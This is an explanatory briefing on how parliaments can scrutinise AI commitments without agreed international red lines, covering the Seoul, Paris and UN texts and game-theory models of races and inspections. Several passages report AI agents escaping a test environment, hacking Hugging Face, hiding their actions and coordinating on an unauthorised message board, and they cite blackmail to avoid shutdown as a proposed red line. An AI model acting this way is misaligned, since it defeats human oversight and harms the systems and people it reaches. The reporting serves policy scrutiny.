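# Checking AI compliance without agreed international red lines or risk thresholds: the task facing parliaments

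## What red lines and risk thresholds are, and what parliaments are asked to check

No international agreement lists the things artificial intelligence (AI) systems must never do or sets a level of risk at which their development or use must stop. A parliamentary committee that asks whether its country allows an unacceptable risk from AI therefore has no common standard for deciding. Governments and companies have still made commitments. Some are in laws, such as the European Union's AI Act. Others are in the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income states, in a recommendation of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, or only in AI companies' own published policies. These texts differ in scope, wording and legal force, but members of parliament still have to judge whether governments and companies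 keep their commitments.

The UK House of Commons met this difficulty in 2026. On 13 October its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry by hearing former employees of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Five weeks later, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first it listed was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Several of the other gaps depend on that one. For example, the committee found that the UK lacks powers to halt the deployment of a model, and an authority with such powers would need to know how much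 danger justifies using them.

### Red lines and risk thresholds

A red line is a ban on building an AI system to do certain things, or using it for certain purposes, whatever the benefit. A risk threshold is a stated level of likely harm above which nobody may develop or deploy a system, or may do so only with set safeguards. Adding safeguards can sometimes bring a system back below a risk threshold, but it doesn't make crossing a red line permissible.

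In practice people use the two terms loosely. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions". Yet it also cites the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities that uses "red lines" and "risk thresholds" as alternatives. It is safer for a committee to check whether the text of a commitment allows the activity under some conditions than to rely on the heading.

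Developers can base a risk threshold on quantitative or qualitative measures, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that existing AI thresholds are largely qualitative or describe an ability. A typical phrase is "meaningful uplift", meaning real help towards a biological weapon, but nobody has agreed how much help is meaningful.

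AI rules often use two more specific kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving real help to a novice making a biological weapon, that triggers duties. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), that brings a model under a rule. Both mainly target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Computation is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a rough substitute. Participants at a December 2025 expert meeting in London, summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), warned that better algorithms may deliver advanced capabilities with much less computation than before.

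### What a limit can attach to

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) divides red lines into those on harmful uses by people and those on harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, adds a third category, red lines on AI capabilities. A limit can also apply to an outcome, meaning the harm itself. The examples below are illustrative and are not quoted from any law.

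| What the limit attaches to | Example | When an authority can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A use | No public body may run social scoring, which rates people on their conduct and treats them better or worse accordingly | Mostly after someone has put a system to that use |
| A behaviour of the system | No AI system may copy itself to another computer without permission | In tests before release, and from incident records afterwards |
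| A capability | No company may release a model able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon | In tests before release |
| An outcome | No system may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing 1,000 deaths | Before release only by estimate; afterwards by counting the harm |

The last column matters for enforcement. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), regulators can test a capability before a model reaches the market, but they can enforce limits on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm. The paper also found that the twenty jurisdictions focus on use, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities. A committee in one of these jurisdictions may therefore find a clear national ban on social scoring but no rule about a model that can help design a pathogen.

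A limit on behaviour differs from a limit on capability, as the biological weapon example shows. The OECD.AI post treats help with such weapons as a behaviour, so the system must refuse every request for it, including requests designed to trick it. A model that has the dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it would meet that limit and breach a limit on capability. The difference is greatest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and it will still have the knowledge. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that open-weight models are difficult to control once released.

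According to the OECD.AI post, a limit should be precise enough to test. The post recommends marking one point where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This method works well for self-copying, which consists of identifiable actions. It works poorly for "power-seeking", because a system that obtains extra computing time to finish a harmless task may be doing what its user wants.

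AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more exactly a threshold is defined, for instance as a score on a standard test, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to capture. One former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviews dealt with limits on AI systems that carry out AI research, where the feared harm is several steps away from anything a test can measure. The mismatch should be smaller for a ban on self-copying, because the forbidden act is close to the harm.

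### Risk, and how much of it to accept

Traditional risk assessment rests on two estimates, how likely a harmful event is and how severe its consequences would be, as Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) explain in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*. In the simplest version the assessor multiplies them:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose one system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, and a second has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that kills 100. The formula gives both the same risk, an average of 10 deaths a year. Many people would not rank them as equal, because an accident from the first system, though much rarer, would kill 100 times as many people at once.

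The figures in that example are invented, and for many AI risks nobody can supply real ones with confidence. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé use the word "uncertainty" only for cases where assessors cannot reliably estimate probability, severity or both. They say this is often true of AI because there is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and behaviour in controlled tests does not always predict behaviour after release. If experts can say only that the first system's yearly chance of an accident is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the average toll is between 0.1 and 100 deaths a year. A legal limit of 10 deaths would fall inside that range, so a regulator could not say whether the system complied.

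Specialists can narrow the range of estimates, but they cannot say on technical grounds alone whether 10 deaths a year is acceptable given a system's benefits, whether one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total, or who must bear the burden of proof while the range stays wide. *Extreme risks from AI*, a webinar page from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, describes the limit of acceptable risk as a judgement about what a society is willing to accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research.

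People who agree that the decision is political can still disagree sharply about where to set the limit. According to the OECD.AI post, the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, even if developers do not yet know how to reach it; nuclear regulators already work this way. An interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* warned that red lines set too early could hold back beneficial development. Part of the dispute is about facts, some of which better testing may settle. The rest is about how much benefit a country will give up for safety, and voters have as much right to a say in that as engineers do.

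### Four areas of extreme risk

The IPU's webinar page lists four areas in which independent expert assessments see the greatest danger:

- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the systems that command nuclear weapons
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democratic processes
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems

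The evidence for these risks is uneven. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident in the summer of 2026 that involved both cyber capability and loss of control. During an internal evaluation, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet, hacked the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. This shows that such an event is possible, but one incident gives very little basis for estimating how often it will recur or how much damage the next one might do.

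When discussing biological weapons, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in using AI. Such interest is weaker evidence than a measured gain in ability. Experts can look for such a gain with an uplift study, which compares people working alone, people using an AI system and the system working by itself.

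Manipulation is harder to define and prove. The Future Society reports that participants in the London meeting disagreed over what should count as "material" manipulation. They also found it very difficult to prove that an AI system caused a particular psychological harm, since effects vary between people and often appear late. Several argued that requiring quantifiable evidence before any action could mean that nobody ever addresses the harm.

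Concern about loss of control has grown as companies use AI to build more AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 that this practice is speeding up development and that how far it will go is "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary hearing the next day, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

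Other lists are longer. The London participants also discussed autonomous control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons, and human rights and justice. A committee that examined only the IPU's four areas would miss harms such as discriminatory decisions by public bodies, which may be less dramatic but are often easier to document.

### Binding instruments and soft law

What a committee can demand depends on whether the commitment is legally binding. Binding instruments are treaties or laws that create legal duties for those they cover, such as the EU's AI Act and, for states that ratify it, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. Soft law consists of recommendations, declarations or codes that state commitments without creating legal duties, such as the OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation. If a government breaks a binding rule, a court or another body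 with legal powers may be able to act. If it ignores soft law, the consequences are political. Ministers have to explain themselves, and parliament is one of the few places where someone can make them. A company's voluntary pledge also creates no legal duty unless a law or contract gives it force.

Soft law can be more specific than a treaty even though it is not legally binding, so a committee should record an instrument's wording and its legal force separately. The usual tool for comparing standards is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another and shows the gaps. Governments that want to close the gaps have two main options. They can harmonise the standards by adopting a common definition, limit or test, or they can agree to mutual recognition, in which one jurisdiction accepts another's assessment although their rules still differ.

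### The three checks

In parliamentary scrutiny, a parliament examines government action, and through it companies, using questions, inquiries, hearings and reports. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a UK public body that supports parliaments abroad, says in *A democratic vision for AI governance and safety* that members can also summon industry leaders, request records on safety measures and test what they hear by cross-examining experts. For AI commitments, this scrutiny consists of three checks.

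Parliaments are first asked to check whether national law matches the country's international commitments. In a statement to an AI summit, the IPU called parliaments "pivotal" to keeping domestic legislation consistent with human rights and evolving international standards. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights set out the Council of Europe convention alongside domestic discrimination and data protection law, then examined the problems with existing protections. Laws that match international commitments may still not protect people adequately. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country has a legislative and regulatory approach to AI that is fit for purpose.

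Members must also find out whether the government has done what it promised. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto signalled "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. Rough found that by October 2026 the government had introduced no legislation on the subject. It had taken powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. This is the easiest of the three checks because a committee can establish all of it from public records without any agreed red line. However, the committee has no agreed measure for judging whether the promised regulation would have been strict enough.

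The third check is whether regulators hold companies to the rules. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about this after the Hugging Face incident. Her House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies remained sufficient. This check also covers funding, and WFD advises members to use budget scrutiny to ensure that regulators and auditors can afford to monitor AI.

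Sometimes there is no rule for a regulator to enforce. The AI Security Institute tests models but is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. Many companies have already written limits into their own safety policies, and participants in the London meeting suggested that regulators could measure whether companies respect them, according to The Future Society. That would give a committee specific limits to ask about, though each company would have chosen its own and could later change them.

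## Is there an agreed international limit? Attempts from 2024 to 2026

Many of the limits in companies' safety policies stem from a promise AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments also promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risk. Over the next two and a half years, governments, UN officials, campaigners and companies tried several more times to move towards a common limit. The resulting texts are easy to confuse. For example, two came from meetings held in Paris 21 months apart but have little in common.

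### Seoul, May 2024

On 21 May 2024 sixteen AI developers agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The pledge is voluntary and relies on risk thresholds rather than red lines. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

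The companies may define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, so two companies can both keep the pledge with thresholds that nobody can compare. The pledge does help outsiders by requiring companies to explain how they arrived at a threshold, give examples of situations they would find intolerable, and word the threshold so that someone can assess whether a model has breached it. Companies may change their approach later if they publish the reasons.

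How much a parliament can find out about an AI company depends partly on where the company has its headquarters. The companies agreed to take input on thresholds from their "home governments" as appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including those governments. A committee in Washington or Paris can therefore ask its own government what it contributed and received, but the companies made no equivalent promise to countries such as Kenya, where people may use the same models.

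Ministers made the governments' promise the next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Twenty-seven states and the European Union planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. The statement already describes two kinds of capability: meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

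The UK, which co-chaired the summit, said in its press summary, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Ministers had signed something weaker, a plan to identify thresholds "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France.

The governments' thresholds would also have had a different purpose from the companies'. Ministers wanted to establish where risk becomes severe if nobody adds safeguards, but they did not promise to say where development must stop. A government could therefore have kept its Seoul promise without setting any limit on what companies may do.

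The United States and India signed the ministerial statement. China took part in the summit in person but did not sign the statement.

### What became of the governments' promise

The proposals were due before the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France, as host, changed the emphasis. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shift from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, goes further, saying that the organisers removed risk from the discussion rather than just giving it a lower priority, and that participants had to arrange presentations on company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that the programme included no follow-up with the companies that had promised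 in Seoul to publish frameworks in time for Paris. As that title shows, RUSI's writers wanted more attention to risk, but their account of the agenda agrees with CSIS's more neutral one.

The companies' promise therefore came due at a summit that did not check whether they had kept it. More developers had signed up by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Checking was left to outsiders, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, mentions a "Seoul Commitment Tracker" that civil society groups released after the deadline.

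The meeting ended with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI and sets no risk threshold. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that China, India, the European Commission and over 50 other countries signed. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives a total of 61 countries, citing the French presidency. The United States and the UK refused to sign, citing national interest and regulation. Nine months earlier, the United States had signed a plan for shared thresholds, while China had attended but not signed.

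India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Neither of the main texts that governments signed later that year contains a shared threshold from that meeting. In September a group of leaders still referred to capability thresholds without naming one. In November nine states signed a declaration that lists the earlier work it builds on. The list includes the Seoul company commitments but neither of the two February summits.

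The Seoul plan set a deadline but made nobody responsible for reporting whether governments had met it. A parliamentary committee in any of the 27 states can still ask its ministers what proposals they drafted before February 2025, who received them, and who decided to stop. The committee needs no technical knowledge to judge the answers.

### A deadline from campaigners, and two UN bodies

In September 2025, shortly before leaders met at the UN General Assembly, The Future Society and other organisations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The campaigners warned of risks ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and pointed out that developers are giving AI systems more autonomy even though some systems have already behaved deceptively. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The signatories are individuals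 and organisations, so the deadline binds no government. The call also leaves governments to draft the agreement and decide what the red lines would be.

The London expert meeting on unacceptable risks in December 2025 showed how hard it is to agree on a limit. Seventy-six people from 16 countries took part, including staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and frontier AI companies. They discussed red lines in seven areas. Some wanted a ban on hidden communication between AI systems and an outright ban on systems that update their own parameters while running. The Future Society records that such ideas had notable support but not full consensus, even in a group that had come to discuss red lines. Participants also thought that any universal red line on loss of control would first need coordination between the United States and China.

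The UN General Assembly had meanwhile created two bodies, but neither has the power to set an international limit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses scientific evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, brings governments and others together to discuss policy.

The panel can still be useful to a parliament because its evidence is independent of both the national government and the companies. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the panel published an account of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, including the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents had used to coordinate. The analysis describes the UN's processes open to all states as still young, and as a place where agreements between smaller groups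 "might eventually meet".

### Three appeals in September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September that governments widely acknowledge the need to govern AI but have not acted. He called on the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He would draw one at AI systems that escape their testing environment or blackmail developers to avoid being switched off, which he called "too powerful".

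A tester or investigator could identify the behaviour in both examples, so the wording is closer to a usable limit than most diplomatic texts. But Türk did not say whether a company that found such behaviour in a test would have to retrain the model, delete it or stop building models of that size. A speech by a UN official also creates no duty for any state.

Two weeks later, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed a joint text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), at its launch on 21 September. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The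 text remained open for other leaders to sign.

The signatories made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
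- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The last request depends on thresholds, but the text contains neither the thresholds nor any indication of who would set them. Even if a threshold were crossed, the new institution would call a meeting, and nothing in the text requires a company to stop. The request for mandatory testing matters more immediately to parliaments in the signatory countries, because only a legislature can make testing mandatory. A committee can ask when its government intends to introduce a bill.

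On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that year's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

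France, which held the Council presidency, invited four speakers from outside government. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had hacked, asked for mandatory sharing of agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

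Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, came closest to proposing a red line. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, with ways to verify that states comply. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention already forbids its member states from developing such weapons by any means. The ban would therefore mostly add new verification, because inspectors would have to establish what a model can do as well as what a laboratory has made.

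The states at the meeting disagreed on whether to have common rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global governance structures, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology and warned against blocs that force others to take sides. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards.

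At a Security Council briefing, Russia's representative argued that each state should decide its own controls, and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua's Chinese service). The published accounts of the meeting record speeches but no resolution.

### The Paris Declaration, November 2026

France brought governments and companies together again on 9 November. The Dutch foreign ministry published the resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the most detailed of that autumn's texts. Nine states signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States and China are not on the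 list.

Only five of the sixteen companies that first signed in Seoul signed again in Paris. Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI were among those that did not. Australia, Germany and Singapore had joined the Call for Control in September but did not sign in Paris, so a committee shouldn't assume that a government that signed one text has accepted the other.

The declaration contains three commitments. Under the commitment on evaluation, signatories will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository.

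A common framework of this kind would help a parliament compare results. At present, two laboratories can test how much the same model helps with biological weapons but use different tasks and scoring, so their figures cannot be compared. With a shared method, both might report, for example, that a model raised novices' success rate from 10% to 25%. The declaration standardises the measurement but does not set a limit, so whether 25% is too much remains open.

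The commitment on responsibility has the strongest wording. Signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", meaning those that national authorities have established or recognised. The promise therefore varies by country and requires little where an authority has set no standard. The UK, for example, signed about a week before the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the country had no defined risk thresholds.

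Under the same heading, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to support independent evaluation is weaker because it applies only where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and in line with existing arrangements. On "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, they only acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it. The declaration is therefore weakest on open-weight models, which are the most exposed to that technique.

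The remaining commitment concerns information sharing, reporting and early warning. Signatories recognise the value of agreeing how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious ones. They will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but do not promise to create one. Governments commit more firmly to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation.

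The declaration contains no deadlines for these commitments, no risk or capability thresholds, and no list of forbidden uses or behaviours. Parliaments in the nine states can still check several of its promises. For example, they can check whether the government has published evaluation findings in the agreed format and whether it has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A committee could also ask ministers for the dates by which they will meet the commitments.

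### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have dealt with the subject mainly between themselves. In September 2026 they reached a deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he did not explain what these would be, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting used a different phrase, saying that AI should remain "always under human control".

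The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If both governments confirmed this, it would be close to a red line on one use of AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) reports no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Other parliaments therefore have no text to examine, only an official's description of a private conversation, which is weak evidence of what a state has accepted.

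### Since the Paris Declaration

The UK and Norway, which had both signed in Paris, issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026) three days later. It covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. The statement deepens cooperation between two states that already largely agreed, but does nothing to bring in the states that had stayed out.

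In early December, pressure came from companies again when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Google had not signed the Paris Declaration a month earlier. A committee can ask each company which limit it would accept in law and what it would then have to stop doing. The appeals do not change the legal position until one or more governments write a response into a legal instrument.

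### The attempts compared

| Attempt | Who put their name to it | United States government | Chinese government | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more later | Not a party | Not a party | Each company sets its own |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Signed | Attended, did not sign | None; a plan to propose thresholds by February 2025 |
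| AI Action Summit statement, Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries by the French count | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Individuals and organisations | Not a party | Not a party | None; asks for an agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Türk's speech, 7 September 2026 | One UN official | Not a party | Not a party | Two examples of behaviour, with no legal force |
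| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission at launch | Had not signed by 22 September | Had not signed by 22 September | None; mentions capability thresholds without naming any |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | No text to sign | Opposed new global governance structures | Defended each country's free choice of technology | None |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies | Did not sign | Did not sign | None; promises a common evaluation framework |
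| Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No published agreement on limits | Spoke of "joint guardrails" | Spoke of human control | None in writing |

As of early December 2026, less than a month before the campaigners' deadline, governments had not agreed on any international red line for AI or any common risk threshold. Existing treaties on biological and chemical weapons still apply when someone uses AI to make such weapons. For any other specific limit, a committee has to cite national or regional law or a company's published policy.

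## Why governments have not agreed

The lack of agreement has five main explanations: governments want limits on different things, they compete with one another, some reject international control in principle, the tests are immature, and the talks take place in forums with different members. These explanations overlap, but a committee should ask about them separately. If a minister says the tests are too weak, the committee can ask what the government is spending on better ones. But better tests will not change the position of a government that objects to international control in principle.

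### Limits on different things

Some governments see AI mainly as a human rights issue and want limits on uses, such as scanning faces in a crowd or using an algorithm to decide who receives welfare payments. Others see it mainly as a security problem and want limits on capabilities, whoever runs the system.

In September 2026, speakers at the UN asked for limits on both the uses and the capabilities of AI. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a limit on a use, saying that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines", as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* A day later, France based its argument on capabilities. It told the Security Council that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful applications, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Earlier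 that month, countries had brought competing proposals to the Human Rights Council, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

These differences are usually easier to settle than a race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory test scenarios for AI models, classes standard-setting as a coordination problem. Every party gains from a common rule, though each may prefer a different one, and nobody gains much by breaking the rule once it is chosen. Governments could also trade, with one side accepting a ban on a use in return for a limit on a capability.

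The differences therefore explain why a long list of red lines is hard to negotiate, but not why governments have failed to agree on a short one. Some of their demands already overlap. According to 尚 and 谭, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that humans must always keep the final decision over military AI, and that states should act against terrorists who misuse the technology. The first demand is close to what Guterres asked for.

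### Competition and the fear of being overtaken

A state that stops at a line may lose ground to a rival that does not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which a country's security depends on its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's:

security = own capability − weight × rival's capability

If the weight is 1 and both countries have a capability of 100, each has a security score of 0. If the first country then pauses while the second advances to 120, the first country's score falls to −20, although its own systems are as good as before.

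President Trump reasoned similarly at the General Assembly in September 2026. "We're leading now over China by a lot," he said, and promised to keep that lead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

A table of outcomes for two countries shows why such reasoning can prevent an agreement that both would like. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. Each country decides whether to stop at an agreed line or continue past it, without knowing what the other will do.

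| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 30, B gets 30 | A gets 0, B gets 50 |
| **A continues** | A gets 50, B gets 0 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

If country B stops, country A gets 30 by stopping and 50 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 10 by continuing. Continuing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 10 each, although they would have got 30 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not solve it, because each country still gains by breaking the promise.

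Verification changes the numbers. Suppose the two countries sign an agreement with inspections that cost each of them 5 points and have an 80% chance of exposing a secret breach in time. If inspectors expose a breach, the other country resumes development and both end up with the 10 points of an open race. A country that cheats now has a 20% chance of getting 50 and an 80% chance of getting 10:

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 13

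The country that kept its word has an 80% chance of getting 10 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, so its expected gain is 3 after the cost of inspections.

| | B keeps the agreement | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | A gets 25, B gets 25 | A gets 3, B gets 13 |
| **A secretly breaks it** | A gets 13, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B complies, A now does better by complying too, with 25 points instead of 13. But if A expects B to cheat, A still does better by cheating, with 5 points instead of 3. Inspections make restraint possible but don't guarantee it, because each country still needs some reason to believe that the other will comply.

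The inspections also have to expose breaches in time. With these numbers, complying is the better choice only if the chance of that is above 50%. At 40%, the expected score is 29 points for cheating and 25 for complying, so the agreement fails.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) argues that this chance would shrink during a pause. Computing power keeps growing while development is frozen, so a country that secretly resumes can reach the frozen frontier sooner. In Gan's example, the second-placed country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. The agreement is sustainable for about 19 months, after which deterring a breach would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but the reasoning suggests that a committee examining a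 proposed pause should ask whether inspections would become more frequent over time.

Whether inspectors could check compliance is partly a technical question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, even at short notice. It lists several difficulties: better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for training, developers can spread training over many sites, and inspectors may struggle to tell permitted computing from forbidden training when the operator is trying to deceive them. The states under inspection would also have to cooperate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that they may refuse to limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same.

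The race may be less inevitable than the first table implies, because that table leaves out a disaster that would hit both countries. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include one in a model of two states deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the same risk applied to the first table whether one country raced or both did, and a disaster would take 200 points from each country, the expected loss would be 30 points. Racing alone would then be worth 50 − 30 = 20 points, less than the 30 points for stopping together. A country that trusted its rival to stop would therefore do better by stopping too, even without inspectors.

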